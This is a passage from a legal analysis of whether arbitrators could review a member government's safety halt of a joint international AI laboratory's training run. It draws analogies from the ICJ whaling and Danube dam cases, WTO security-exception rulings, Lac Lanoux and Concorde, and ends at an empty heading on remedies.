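When the ICJ limited France's power over embassies in 2020, it cited *Djibouti v. France* (2008) for a duty to act reasonably as well as in good faith. The cited passage mentions only good faith. The word "reasonably" came from Djibouti's argument, which the Court recorded without adopting. The Court has therefore become somewhat stricter about discretionary powers, but it has not yet applied the duty to act reasonably to a clause that uses the word "considers".

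### Japan's research whaling

The 1946 whaling convention lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers and on whatever conditions it "thinks fit". Japan used this power to run JARPA II, a programme in the Southern Ocean that began in 2005. Australia argued that the programme was commercial whaling in disguise.

In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the ICJ held that the words "thinks fit" did not leave it to Japan alone to decide whether its whaling programme was for research. The court asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives.

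This test let the Court set motive aside. The programme could still have been for research even if officials also wanted to sell whale meat or protect jobs. But those aims could not justify killing more whales than the research reasonably required.

The Court held by twelve votes to four that the permits were not for scientific research, and it based this decision on the numbers. Japan planned to take about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks each year, and said it needed all three species to study how they competed for food. In the first seven seasons it killed eighteen fin whales in total and no humpbacks, yet it did not revise its plan. The minke catch also fell far short of the target, and was 103 in the 2012–13 season. Japan told the Court that the smaller catches could still produce useful results, which made it harder to explain why it had needed 850. After killing about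 3,600 minke whales, it could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, neither on the programme's objectives.

Arbitrators could compare a halt with its stated reason in the same way. Suppose a member halts a run to find out whether the model is hiding dangerous abilities. A week of tests would fit that reason, even though it would cost the Laboratory $70 million. If the member does no tests for thirty days and refuses to let anyone else test the model, the halt does not serve its stated reason, whatever the government privately wants.

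The article *The ICJ Whaling Case* objects that the Court borrowed its test from WTO case law and judged the programme by Japan's own objectives. It adds that the Court adopted a definition of science while denying that it was doing so. A careful member could exploit a test based on its own objectives by announcing only that it wanted time to reflect on safety. Arbitrators would have little to measure its conduct against and would need their own view of what a sensible safety pause looks like, a judgement the model clause seems to leave to the member.

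### Russia's transit bans

In January 2016 Russia closed its border with Ukraine to goods bound for Kazakhstan. Lorries and trains had to go through Belarus instead, and from July some goods could not cross Russia at all without special permission. Russia relied on Article XXI(b)(iii) of the GATT, which lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in time of war "or other emergency in international relations". Russia asked the panel hearing Ukraine's complaint to do no more than note that it had invoked the article.

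A WTO panel (2019) held that the words "which it considers" did not extend to the existence of an emergency. It reasoned that the drafters had listed particular circumstances to limit the exception, and that the list would be pointless if each state could decide for itself whether they existed. The panel described an emergency as armed conflict, the threat of it, or serious tension or instability in or around a state, and excluded ordinary political and economic quarrels.

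The panel left the rest mainly to Russia, within limits that it derived from good faith:

- A state may define its own essential security interests, but it may not relabel trade interests as security interests.
- It has to describe those interests well enough to show that they are genuine. The further the situation is from armed conflict, the more detail it has to give.
- Its measures must meet "a minimum requirement of plausibility" as a way of protecting those interests.
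- If they do, the state alone decides whether they are necessary.

Russia won although it explained very little. It described a hypothetical country with unrest just across its border, and confirmed only indirectly that it meant Ukraine. The panel found this "minimally satisfactory" because the UN General Assembly had already recognised the situation as involving armed conflict. A member that halted the Laboratory's run the day after the model had publicly broken into a hospital's computers could probably be almost as brief, but a member relying on secret intelligence about a run that appeared to be going normally would have to say more.

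Ukraine argued that Russia was retaliating for Ukraine's trade agreement with the European Union. The panel accepted that the 2016 restrictions were a direct response to that agreement, but called this "only a partial explanation", because Ukraine's turn towards the EU was itself part of the crisis. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, an article on the trade effects, finds obvious economic motives behind the restrictions and questions whether they were plausible as security measures. That criticism shows how weak the panel's test is. A state with both a real emergency and a commercial motive can pass it, because the panel did not ask which mattered more.

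The ruling helps the other eight members by weakening the argument that founders who leave out a clause against abuse must have meant to allow it. Article XXI contains no ban on abuse like the one in the chapeau of Article XX, and the WTO panel acknowledged that the article's text does not expressly attach such a condition to the discretion that the words "which it considers" give a state. The panel still imposed the duty of good faith, citing US–Shrimp among other authorities. However, like the United States in US–Shrimp, Russia was using an exception to an existing obligation, and the Laboratory's agreement may not contain one.

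The panel's division between Russia's judgement and its own only partly fits the model clause, where everything after "it considers that" depends on the member's opinion, including whether there is a risk, how serious it is and whether the run causes it. Arbitrators could decide only a few facts for themselves, such as whether the Laboratory was training a model at all. They would still have to interpret the clause's wording, however. If a government sincerely considered that a model would put its accountants out of work, arbitrators could hold that unemployment is not a "safety risk", just as a trade interest is not a security interest.

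### Later security rulings and the American position

*Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property Rights* (2020) shows how a state can fail the plausibility test. After breaking off relations with Qatar in 2017, Saudi Arabia prevented a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers and did not prosecute pirates who were selling the broadcaster's programmes. A WTO panel found the restriction on hiring lawyers plausible as part of ending contact with Qatar, but saw no connection between tolerating piracy and Saudi security. By the same reasoning, arbitrators might accept a halt at a data centre where the model's weights had been stolen, but reject a halt on the same day at a site with different weights, staff and security.

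In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against the steel and aluminium tariffs that President Trump had imposed in 2018, because the United States could not show an emergency. According to *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232* (2022), the American case rested on a worldwide glut of steel, which the panel hearing China's complaint did not accept as an emergency. *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs*, from the American think tank CSIS, counts four such defeats, followed by an American victory over the duties that China had imposed in response. These cases are weak guides to the model clause, which has no separate requirement of an emergency. But China's defeat should warn the Laboratory's other members that a state that retaliates on its own authority may end up in breach itself.

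The American government rejects this whole line of rulings. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, by the law firm Akin Gump, quotes the government's submission in the Russian case, which argued that national security issues are political and unsuitable for WTO review. An American diplomat called the 2019 ruling "unpersuasive" when WTO members adopted it, according to the Washington Examiner's *US objects to WTO ruling limiting national security justification for tariffs*.

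In March 2026 the United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) asked WTO members to adopt an official interpretation of the security exception. Each state would decide for itself whether its action was necessary and whether an emergency existed, and a panel would only record that the state had invoked the exception. The paper argues that litigation is futile because no state will withdraw a measure it thinks essential to its security. World Trade Scanner's *Steel Trade Wars Debated in WTO* (2026) reports that the United States again justified its steel measures under Article XXI at a WTO committee meeting that April.

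An official interpretation needs the support of three-quarters of the WTO's members. The need for one suggests that the present text does not clearly have the meaning Washington wants, although the United States presents its proposal as a clarification. The negotiating history is also awkward for the United States, because in July 1947 its delegate told the other negotiators that the exception must not be so broad that countries could use security as a cover for commercial measures.

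The same delegate said that nobody could accuse a state of violating the charter by acting under the exception, but that a state harmed by such action should be able to seek redress. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) points out that an American paper of December 2024 took a similar view. The American paper directed injured states to a "non-violation" complaint, in which a state claims back lost trade benefits without alleging a breach. The 2026 paper's section on security does not mention that remedy. Under such an arrangement, arbitrators for the Laboratory would never judge a member's motives but might still rebalance the costs.

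The American position could work against the United States in a joint AI project. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would host half of the data centres, and the switches exist mainly to restrain it. It would therefore often be the injured party, asking arbitrators to review another government's safety judgement, and the halting member could cite American submissions to the WTO in its own defence.

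### Leaving a treaty over "extraordinary events"

In fields where states fear for their survival, the nearest equivalent to the model clause is found in arms control treaties. Article X of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) allows a party to withdraw "if it decides that extraordinary events", related to the treaty's subject matter, have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give three months' notice and identify the events. In December 2001 the United States invoked a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Russia called the decision a mistake but did not try to stop the withdrawal.

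North Korea's exit from the NPT is harder to classify. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to inspect two sites it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. On 12 March North Korea gave notice of withdrawal, citing joint military exercises by the United States and South Korea and the agency's alleged bias. The treaty's three depositary governments, the United States, Britain and Russia, questioned whether these were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed it needed to wait only one more day. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, and the UN Security Council then demanded that it retract its withdrawal.

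Finke writes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT as legitimate. But no court has ruled on it, and the NPT has no clause that sends such disputes to a court. North Korea has acted as a non-member since the withdrawal.

North Korea might have won if plausibility had been the only test. Its government may well have feared an attack, and large military exercises nearby are at least arguably connected with a treaty on nuclear weapons. But its timing counts against it, because it left just as inspectors were closing in. This resembles Cheng's example of a party that leaves a treaty when it learns that its partner is about to invoke it. If a Laboratory member halted a run the day before inspectors were due to check its data centre for diverted chips, arbitrators could accept that its stated fear was reasonable but doubt that it halted the run because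 of that fear.

The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty expressly requires states to "refrain from any abuse of the right of verification", according to the text published by the CTBTO, the organisation created to run it. The treaty's withdrawal clause, which lets each state decide whether extraordinary events have occurred, contains no such restriction. Sceptics can fairly conclude that governments protect their right to leave more strongly than their right to inspect. A halt power falls somewhere between the two, because a state can stop the project's main work while remaining a member.

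Halt clauses also differ from withdrawal clauses in how much notice they can require. Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal from an agreement limiting AI, which is about how long the fastest builders have needed to complete a very large data centre. That would give the remaining parties time to respond to a rival. But a halt power would be practically useless if a member had to wait four months before stopping a dangerous run.

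### A scale of review

The table orders these rulings and arguments by how closely each would let arbitrators examine a halt, starting with the least demanding standard.

| Standard | What arbitrators would check | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| No review | That the member invoked the clause | The American position at the WTO |
| Honesty | That the member's actual reason was a safety risk | *Djibouti v. France* |
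| Plausibility | Also that it explained the risk, and that a halt could conceivably reduce it | *Russia – Traffic in Transit* |
| Proper purpose | Also that it ignored irrelevant factors and considered narrower measures | Judge Keith's declaration |
| Reasonableness | That the form and length of the halt suited its stated aim | *Whaling in the Antarctic* |
| Full reassessment | That the risk really existed | The American treaties with Nicaragua and Iran |

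Plausibility is probably the right standard of review for the model clause. Having no review at all would be hard to reconcile with the Laboratory's arbitration clause, which makes no exception for halts. A halting member could argue that the founders wrote "it considers" to rule out review, but neither the ICJ nor the WTO panels accepted that argument from states relying on similar wording, even in disputes about intelligence or armed conflict.

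Arbitrators could instead test only whether the state acted honestly, but in practice they could hardly do so without considering plausibility. They cannot observe what a government believes, and one of the few ways to test its sincerity is to ask whether someone who feared this danger might have taken this step.

The clause's wording makes a stricter standard less likely. If a court fully reassessed the member's judgement, the words "it considers" would have no effect. The Court applied a reasonableness standard in *Whaling* only because Japan's discretion did not extend to the purpose of its permits, while the model clause leaves the whole safety judgement to the member. The best argument for a stricter standard is the reasonable-grounds test in the 2020 embassy ruling, but that case did not involve a clause that says "considers".

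The panel in Russia's case demanded more explanation the further a situation was from armed conflict. By analogy, arbitrators might reasonably demand more explanation from a member as a halt went on and the immediate danger passed. An alarming test result could be enough on the first day, but by the thirtieth, after $300 million in losses, arbitrators could expect the member to explain what it had learned and why the run was still unsafe.

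The member misled by the faulty test would meet the plausibility standard, at least until it had time to check the result. The minister frightened by a newspaper report might not meet it, despite being sincere, because the report had so little to do with the run. A member that wanted a larger share of the profits and could cite a minor but real test failure would probably meet it unless its partners could prove the failure was a pretext.

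## Joint projects stopped by one partner: the Danube dams and Concorde

In 1989 Hungary stopped work on its share of a joint dam system on the Danube because it feared for its drinking water and wetlands. Unlike France, Japan and Russia, it had no treaty clause that left some of the judgement to it. The International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997) is probably the closest an international court has come to judging a safety halt in a joint technical project. Fourteen of the fifteen judges held that Hungary had not been entitled to stop.

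### The treaty and the halt

On 16 September 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty to build two sets of locks with power stations, one at Gabčíkovo in what is now Slovakia and the other about 120 kilometres downstream at Nagymaros in Hungary. The treaty described them as a "single and indivisible" system. The two states would share the costs and electricity equally and jointly own the main structures. They also promised to protect nature and water quality.

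The partners planned to run Gabčíkovo mainly at times of peak electricity demand. A dam at Dunakiliti, on Hungarian territory, would hold the river back in a reservoir of 60 square kilometres and release it through a canal to the turbines. Nagymaros would even out the resulting changes in water level downstream. Either partner could therefore ruin the design by not building its part.

By spring 1989 the dam at Gabčíkovo was 85 per cent complete and the one at Dunakiliti 90 per cent, but work on the Nagymaros dam had hardly begun. Public and scientific opposition was growing in Hungary, and on 13 May the Hungarian government suspended the works at Nagymaros until it had the results of new studies, due by 31 July. In June it promised to finish its work in the Gabčíkovo sector on time, but in July it extended the halt at Nagymaros to 31 October and suspended work at Dunakiliti. On 27 October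 it abandoned Nagymaros.

Czechoslovakia had protested from the start. In late October it offered to limit or even exclude peak operation, and to extend the Nagymaros deadlines by fifteen months so that Hungary could study the ecology. In return, Hungary would have to start preparing at once to close the river at Dunakiliti. When the two governments could not agree, Czechoslovakia turned to Variant C, a plan that did not need Hungary's cooperation. It built a dam at Čunovo, ten kilometres upstream of Dunakiliti, where both banks were on its own territory. In May 1992 Hungary declared the treaty terminated. That October Czechoslovakia closed the river and sent 80 to 90 per cent of the Danube's water into the canal.

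Hungary applied to the Court as the damming began, but acknowledged that the Court had no jurisdiction. The 1977 treaty left disputes to the two governments to settle. The Court could hear the case only because Hungary and Slovakia, which had become independent in January 1993, signed a special agreement that April to submit the dispute to it.

### How Hungary's plea of necessity failed

Both sides accepted that the treaty did not allow either of them to suspend the work alone. Hungary therefore pleaded "ecological necessity" to excuse its suspension. Hungary accepted that it would still owe compensation even if the plea succeeded. The Court added that necessity does not end a treaty, and that the duty to perform revives as soon as the necessity passes.

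The Court took the test from a draft by the International Law Commission and held that its conditions reflected customary law. A state must satisfy all of them and is "not the sole judge" of whether it has.

The state must first be protecting an essential interest. Hungary met this condition easily, because the International Court of Justice accepted that a state's natural environment can be such an interest even when the state's survival is not at stake. A government that stopped an AI training run to prevent a disaster on its territory would presumably meet it too.

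Hungary did not meet the second condition, a grave and imminent peril. It had warned that the water in the reservoir above Nagymaros would deteriorate, but this danger was long-term and depended on how much the partners used peak operation, and they had not yet settled the final rules for that. The threat to Budapest's drinking water was more serious. Hungary argued that the dam would erode the riverbed downstream, where wells supplied two-thirds of the city's water. The Court replied that dredging for building materials before 1980 had already lowered the bed there to the depth the treaty required, so the project was not the only source of the danger. Around Gabčíkovo, Hungary feared damage to groundwater and wetlands, but conceded that this would come mainly from slow natural processes whose effects were hard to assess.

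Hungary also failed to show that stopping was the only way to protect its interest. It could have regularly tipped gravel into the river below Nagymaros to counter the erosion, or purified river water for Budapest. The Court acknowledged that purification would have cost more, but did not think this decisive. In the Gabčíkovo sector, Hungary could have used the dam on its own territory to send more water down the old riverbed. The treaty allowed a partner to take extra water in exchange for a smaller share of the electricity.

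Finally, a state cannot rely on a necessity that it helped to create. Hungary had signed the treaty after many scientific studies. In 1983 it asked to slow the work down, mainly for economic reasons. In February 1989 it agreed with Czechoslovakia to speed the work up by fifteen months, but it stopped work three months later. The Court recognised that political upheaval in Hungary had made policy hard to coordinate, but still held that Hungary's own acts and omissions would have prevented it from relying on necessity.

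The Court did not need to consider one more condition, that the halt must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state.

### Why uncertainty was not enough

Without deciding whose scientists were right, the judges held that Hungary's uncertainties, however serious, could not by themselves establish a peril, and that "mere apprehension" of a possible one was not enough. A distant danger could count as imminent only if the state could show at the time that the danger was certain and inevitable.

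Hungary's own evidence did not meet this standard. In June 1989 its deputy prime minister reported that a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences thought the risk of building the system as planned was unacceptable, but could not say for certain that the harm would occur. The committee also wrote that a reliable forecast would require at least five years of monitoring after Gabčíkovo was complete, so Hungary could not have obtained the proof it needed to stop the project before then.

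An AI project could easily face the same difficulty. Suppose the Laboratory's engineers put the chance that a model will escape human control at 5 per cent, and say they can reduce the uncertainty only by completing the run and testing the result. Many governments would consider a 5 per cent chance of such a disaster ample reason to stop. Under the Court's test, however, it would probably count as only a possibility, so the plea would fail.

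This matters most for a project like the one Forethought proposes, in which founders have kill switches but no written right to use them. If the founding treaty obliged them to support approved runs, a founder that used its switch would be in Hungary's position. Its partners could argue that it should have disconnected the data centre from outside networks instead, even if that cost more. If it had voted to speed up the run three months earlier, they could also argue that it had helped to create the danger.

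Hungary had wanted the Court to give more weight to precaution, the idea that states should act against serious or irreversible harm before science can prove the harm. Nagy (2022), who was one of Hungary's lawyers and says he still shares its position, regrets in *Buds to Blossom Later* that the Court did not apply the principle. By his account, precaution has become more influential since 1997, but lawyers still debate its exact content, especially outside the EU. The necessity test has lasted. Köböl-Benda's conference report *Gabčikovo-Nagymaros Project Case Judgment* (2023) notes that the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea drew on the Court's account of necessity in the *M/V "Saiga"* case in 1999.

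### The limits on the other partner's response

Czechoslovakia also lost part of the case. Slovakia defended Variant C as the closest possible substitute for the original project, and alternatively as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act by which an injured state presses a wrongdoer to comply. The International Court of Justice held by nine votes to six that Czechoslovakia could build the structures, since it could still have abandoned them if the partners had reached an agreement. By ten votes to five, it held that putting them into operation was unlawful. Hungary had agreed to divert the river only as part of a joint system with shared benefits, and it did not lose its right to a fair share of the water through its breach. The court rejected the countermeasure defence because taking control of most of a shared river was out of proportion to the injury.

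The Laboratory's other eight members might respond to a halt similarly, by copying the half-trained model to a data centre that the halting member cannot switch off, finishing the run there and keeping the profits for themselves. By analogy, they could prepare the second site while they negotiated, but finishing the run and keeping all the profits might put them in breach too. Their case would be better if they preserved the halting member's share of the benefits, which Czechoslovakia did not do for Hungary.

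The other eight members would also be taking a risk, because a countermeasure is lawful only in response to an unlawful act. If arbitrators later found that the first halt was a proper use of the model clause, the eight could not defend their own actions as countermeasures.

### What the Court ordered and what followed

Hungary's termination of the treaty had no legal effect. When Hungary gave notice in May 1992, Czechoslovakia had not yet diverted the river and so had not breached the treaty. Hungary had also given only six days' notice, and its own earlier breach had led to Variant C. The treaty therefore remained in force even though both partners had violated it.

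The Court ordered Hungary and Slovakia to negotiate in good faith on how to achieve the treaty's aims, including environmental protection, and to operate the remaining works jointly unless they agreed otherwise. It did not order them to build the original system. By 1997 Gabčíkovo had been running for nearly five years and both sides had given up peak operation, so building Nagymaros no longer had any point. Each state owed the other compensation, but the Court suggested they could cancel their claims against each other. Hungary would have to pay its share of the costs of Čunovo if it wanted a share of the benefits.

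Slovakia returned to the International Court of Justice in September 1998 to ask for an additional judgment, complaining that Hungary was unwilling to carry out the first, according to the Court's press release *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (2017). The two governments then resumed talks. Slovakia withdrew its request in 2017, nearly twenty years after the first judgment, and both states kept the right to make a new request.

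Nagy writes that Slovakia still fully controls the water and navigation in the canal, and that Hungary receives no compensation for its share of the river's power. The two countries do cooperate on the water supply. Rádio RSI English's *Slovakia Continues Water Support for Hungary* reports that Slovakia will keep delivering the agreed volume despite a drought that has brought the Danube to historic lows.

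Hungary's halt was unlawful, but Hungary never had to build the dam it had abandoned. The main consequence was that it lost control over the river upstream. A member of the Laboratory might likewise stop a training run for so long that newer methods made the model obsolete and nobody wanted to finish it. Arbitrators could then find a breach but do nothing useful about the run.

Later events did not show whether Hungary had been right. Nobody can observe what Nagymaros would have done to Budapest's wells. Gabčíkovo runs more or less continuously, and the river has been much cleaner since socialist heavy industry collapsed, so the threat of pollution to the groundwater has fallen. But Nagy quotes a 2017 study by Mária Petrášová-Šibíková and colleagues that found slow degradation of the floodplain forests. A halted training run would leave even less evidence, since nobody could observe whether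 the finished model would have been dangerous.

### A right to halt and an excuse for halting

Hungary had promised to build, so it had to justify stopping. A member that uses the model clause without abusing it needs no excuse, so it doesn't have to prove a grave and imminent peril or show that nothing else would have worked.

Pleading necessity would do little to help a member that abused the clause. A member that invented a risk to gain a larger share of the profits would have no peril to prove. The plea would also fail if a member's minister had panicked over a newspaper report, even if the run later turned out to have been dangerous, because a state has to establish the peril as it stood when the state acted.

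The clause also would not have covered everything Hungary did. Suppose the 1977 treaty had let either partner suspend work if it considered that continuing created a serious environmental risk. The first halt, from 13 May to 31 July, would probably have been lawful, since Hungary had a plausible concern, a stated purpose and an end date. At the Laboratory's assumed cost of $10 million a day, a 79-day halt like this one would cost $790 million. It is less clear that the July extension would have been lawful. Hungary wanted time for further study, but its own Academy had said that a reliable forecast depended on monitoring a finished system, which a suspension could not provide. Abandoning Nagymaros in October would clearly have breached the treaty, because the clause would have allowed Hungary only to suspend work.

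### Whether uncertain peril should count in judging good faith

The other eight members might still cite the Danube judgment against a halt under the model clause. They could argue that a reasonable government does not stop a $10 million-a-day project over a danger it cannot establish.

Arbitrators should reject that argument. The clause refers to a "serious safety risk", and a risk can be serious while remaining uncertain. Any state can plead necessity without a clause, so a halt power that required an established peril would add very little. Founders who include a halt power have presumably chosen to let members act earlier than necessity would allow. This is a form of precaution, and it applies because the founders agreed to it, whether or not general international law has adopted the precautionary principle.

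Necessity also differs from good faith in that its conditions do not mention motive. In Nagy's account, Slovakia portrayed Hungary's environmental arguments as a pretext, first for economic aims and later for political ones. The Court rejected Hungary's plea of necessity without deciding whether that was true, so Hungary could have been entirely sincere and still have lost. A state facing a real and immediate peril could also meet every condition while hoping to profit from the halt.

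Some of the facts the Court considered would still be useful as evidence. If a member voted in February to speed up a run and halted it in May, arbitrators could ask what it had learned in between. A new test result would be a good answer. They could also ask why it had turned down an offer of the kind Czechoslovakia made, such as a slower schedule with time for tests. An unexplained refusal would not make the halt unlawful, but it would suggest that safety was not the member's real concern.

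The judgment's passage on good faith helps the eight most. The International Court of Justice held that, in this case, the purpose of the treaty and the intentions of the parties should prevail over its literal application. Good faith obliged both states to apply the treaty "in a reasonable way" and so that its purpose could be realised. This supports Cheng's view that good faith includes reasonableness, and it would help the eight against a member that relied on the words "where it considers" alone. However, the judges were telling two states how to rescue a treaty that neither had properly performed, not limiting a power that the treaty gave to one of them. They also refused to give any of the treaty's aims absolute priority. If the Laboratory's agreement aimed both to build advanced AI and to build it safely, a cautious member could rely on the same passage.

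### Concorde and the cost of leaving

Britain's attempt to leave Concorde shows how a treaty can keep a partner in a joint project without a court ruling. Under the agreement of 29 November 1962, which appears in Heritage Concorde's *1962 Concorde Treaty*, Britain and France would equally share the work, expenditure and sales proceeds of a supersonic airliner. The Labour government that took office in October 1964 inherited a large balance-of-payments deficit and wanted to cancel the project.

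*A Treaty too Far?* (Johnman and Lynch, 2002) explains why Britain did not withdraw from Concorde. Ministers discovered that the agreement was a full international treaty rather than a commercial contract, and that a partner that withdrew could face heavy financial penalties. The argument inside government was that cancelling would probably cost more than carrying on. Britain stayed, and Concorde entered commercial service in 1976.

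In November 1964, the aviation minister, Roy Jenkins, told MPs that the Concorde treaty did not provide for indemnities if the project ended, according to Hansard (1964), the official record of Parliament. A minister confirmed in Hansard (1973) that it had no break clause either. Any penalty would therefore have had to come from the general law on breach of treaties, and since Britain never left, no tribunal decided what it would have owed. The treaty also had no provision for France to finish the aircraft alone, according to Hansard (1974).

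Concorde is more relevant to whether the law can influence a government before anyone goes to court than to how a court would rule. The prospect of an unknown bill kept Britain in a project it wanted to leave, and could also deter a member of the Laboratory from calling a halt, whether its reason was dishonest or sincere. Concorde is a poor guide to how arbitrators would judge an honest halt, because Britain wanted to save money and had no safety concern.

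## Who could rule on a halt, what must be proved and what could be ordered

Britain feared it would have to pay for leaving Concorde, but a member that halts the Laboratory's run can expect to have to pay only if it has consented to a tribunal hearing the case. Governments rarely give that consent once a dispute has begun.

### Routes to a tribunal

Under the model clause, members consent to arbitration in advance, so any of the other eight could start an arbitration over a halt without the halting member's further consent. But the clause doesn't specify who appoints the arbitrators if a member refuses to cooperate, and a member that wants to keep a run stopped has good reason to refuse.

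An older treaty can also supply consent, as it did in the Arbitral Tribunal's *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957), which lawyers usually call *Lac Lanoux*. France planned to generate electricity by damming a lake in the Pyrenees and diverting water that naturally flowed into Spain, and it promised to return the same amount to the river before the border. Spain argued that France needed Spain's agreement first. The arbitrators could decide the dispute because the two countries had signed a general arbitration treaty in 1929. Even if the Laboratory's own agreement named no forum, two of its members might have a similar treaty that covered a halt, but the other seven could not use it.

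Standing declarations accepting the ICJ's jurisdiction would leave large gaps. They apply only between states that have both made one, and the United States ended its own in 1986, after Nicaragua used it to sue. Britain's declaration excludes disputes with Commonwealth countries, so Canada, Australia and New Zealand could not rely on it to sue Britain.

A state can also agree to a case after a dispute has begun. Djibouti sued France over the Borrel file without prior French consent, and France then accepted the Court's jurisdiction. Hungary and Slovakia jointly submitted their dispute to the Court because each had a grievance against the other. A member that is gaining concessions from its halt has less reason to agree.

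If the agreement names no forum and the members have not otherwise consented to one, they can only negotiate or put pressure on one another. The Arbitral Tribunal in Lac Lanoux found no general duty to submit disputes to a third party, and said that a state need not suspend the use of its powers merely because another state disputes them, unless it has promised to do so. Each state judges its own legal position, reasonably and in good faith, and takes the risk that a tribunal will later disagree. The halting member could therefore keep the run stopped despite the others' protests. The member hosting the computers could use the same argument to restart the run if it thought the halt invalid.

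The UN General Assembly could ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion, as it did over the Soviet Union's votes on admitting new UN members. The states involved would not have to consent, but the opinion would not bind them.

### Whether abuse is a matter of "interpretation or application"

The halting member would probably argue that the arbitration clause doesn't cover the complaint. The clause is limited to disputes over the "interpretation or application" of the Agreement, and the Agreement never mentions abuse of rights.

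Whether arbitrators could hear the case depends on how the eight put it. They could hear a claim that the member did not really consider the run dangerous, which disputes whether the model clause applied to this halt. They could also hear a claim that "where it considers" covers only judgements made in good faith, which disputes what the clause means. They probably could not hear a claim that the member broke a customary ban on abuse of rights if the eight did not connect it to any article of the Agreement.

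Ukraine faced this difficulty when it accused Russia of abusing the Genocide Convention, which does not regulate invasions. Lo Giacco describes one way Ukraine tried to overcome it. The Convention's disputes clause covers "fulfilment" as well as interpretation and application, and Ukraine's counsel Harold Koh argued that "fulfilment" included the duty to carry out the Convention in good faith. The majority was not persuaded, but Judges Sebutinde and Robinson, dissenting, treated that duty as part of the Convention's obligations.

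Arbitrators who can decide whether a halt was unlawful can also decide what the member owes. The ICJ held in *LaGrand* (2001) that jurisdiction over a dispute includes the remedies for it, as the United Nations' *Article 30. Cessation and non-repetition* recounts. Germany had sued the United States for not telling two German brothers facing execution in Arizona of their right to consular help.

### The burden and level of proof

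The eight would have to prove abuse, since tribunals do not presume it. In *Certain Iranian Assets* (2023), the United States accused Iran of abusing rights under a 1955 treaty between them, and the ICJ rejected the accusation. In the passage that Lo Giacco quotes, the Court required "compelling evidence" that Iran was using the rights for purposes other than those for which they existed, to the detriment of the United States.

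Basaran overstates the judgment by reading it as requiring proof that a state's sole motive was to damage another. If a member halted a run to get a larger share of the profits, that would not be an abuse under Basaran's test but could be one under the Court's. The level of proof is high on either reading. Basaran also quotes Judge Sebutinde's view, from the Paris embassy case, that a court will find abuse only in "very exceptional circumstances".

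Proving that a state's reason was false does not always win the case. In January 2024 the ICJ decided a separate case Ukraine had brought against Russia, partly over the treatment of Crimean Tatars. The court thought Russia appeared to have used the stated purpose of certain measures as a pretext for targeting people it considered a security threat. But the treaty prohibited racial discrimination, and Ukraine had not proved that Russia chose these people for their ethnic origin. The eight would have an easier task under the model clause, because they would have to prove only that the member never considered the run a serious safety risk, not its real motive.

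Most of the evidence would be in the halting government's files. The ICJ dealt with a similar problem in *Corfu Channel* (1949), after mines in Albanian waters had damaged British warships. Because Albania alone controlled the territory, Britain could rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, but only if the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. The comparison is imperfect because the Laboratory's engineers, though they would not have the minister's emails, would have the run's test results and could show whether the stated danger was plausible.

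If the agreement does not clearly grant a halt power, the halting member may also have to prove that it has one. The tribunal in Lac Lanoux regarded a rule that lets one state veto what another does on its own territory as an essential restriction on sovereignty, and would accept such a rule only on "clear and convincing evidence". A founder that used its switch under Forethought's draft could struggle to meet that standard, because the draft has no clause on the switches.

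### Facts that suggest bad faith

Spain worried that the works at Lake Lanoux would let France cut off the water whenever it liked. The Arbitral Tribunal answered that no rule forbids a state from acquiring the physical means to break its promises. It added that modern technology had given states many such means, and that they had not needed their neighbours' permission to have them. So if a founder had a kill switch, or insisted on having one, that would not be evidence that it intended to misuse it.

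The award is more useful to the eight for its account of how states can break a duty to negotiate. The arbitrators mentioned breaking off talks without justification, causing abnormal delays, disregarding agreed procedures, and systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals or interests. They did not find that France had done any of these things, and France won the case.

Suppose a member halts a run and cancels all technical meetings the day after its partners refuse it a larger share of the profits. It then takes six weeks to review a repair that its engineers would normally check in one, and rejects two other repairs without testing them. Each fact might have an innocent explanation, such as a fault unlike any the engineers had seen before. But if the member offered no explanation, the facts together would be fairly persuasive. A missing incident report would count against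 the member only if the founders had agreed to require one, and the model clause does not require one.

These facts would be evidence of the member's purpose, not separate breaches, because the model clause contains no duty to negotiate. This limits how far the eight can rely on Lac Lanoux. If a member halted a run for a good reason and then behaved rudely, the halt would still be lawful.

The European Court of Human Rights has gone further than the ICJ in inferring motives from circumstances. It applies an article of the European Convention on Human Rights that forbids governments to restrict rights for purposes the Convention does not allow. Lo Giacco reports that the court has found bad faith without direct evidence, for instance where a state detained businessmen until they sold it their companies. A court could draw the same inference if a member lifted its halt as soon as its partners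 paid, although nobody had fixed the alleged fault.

In *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017), the European Court also accepted that an improper purpose can appear after a restriction has begun, which matters for long halts. A member might stop a run in March because of an alarming test, learn in April that the test was wrong, and then notice how anxious its partners are to restart. Its behaviour in March would not prove that it was still acting in good faith in May. The European cases are only persuasive authority for the Laboratory, because they rest on an express article and mostly concern individuals in prison.

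The Arbitral Tribunal's treatment of an earlier French promise supports a similar approach to halts pending an investigation. In 1949 France and Spain agreed to leave the lake as it was while a joint commission of engineers studied the question. The commission met that August and then did nothing for years. The arbitrators held that the promise could last only while the commission showed some real activity. They were interpreting a promise, not judging an abuse, but arbitrators might reason the same way if a member halted the Laboratory's run "pending tests" and nobody carried out any.

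### What arbitrators could order

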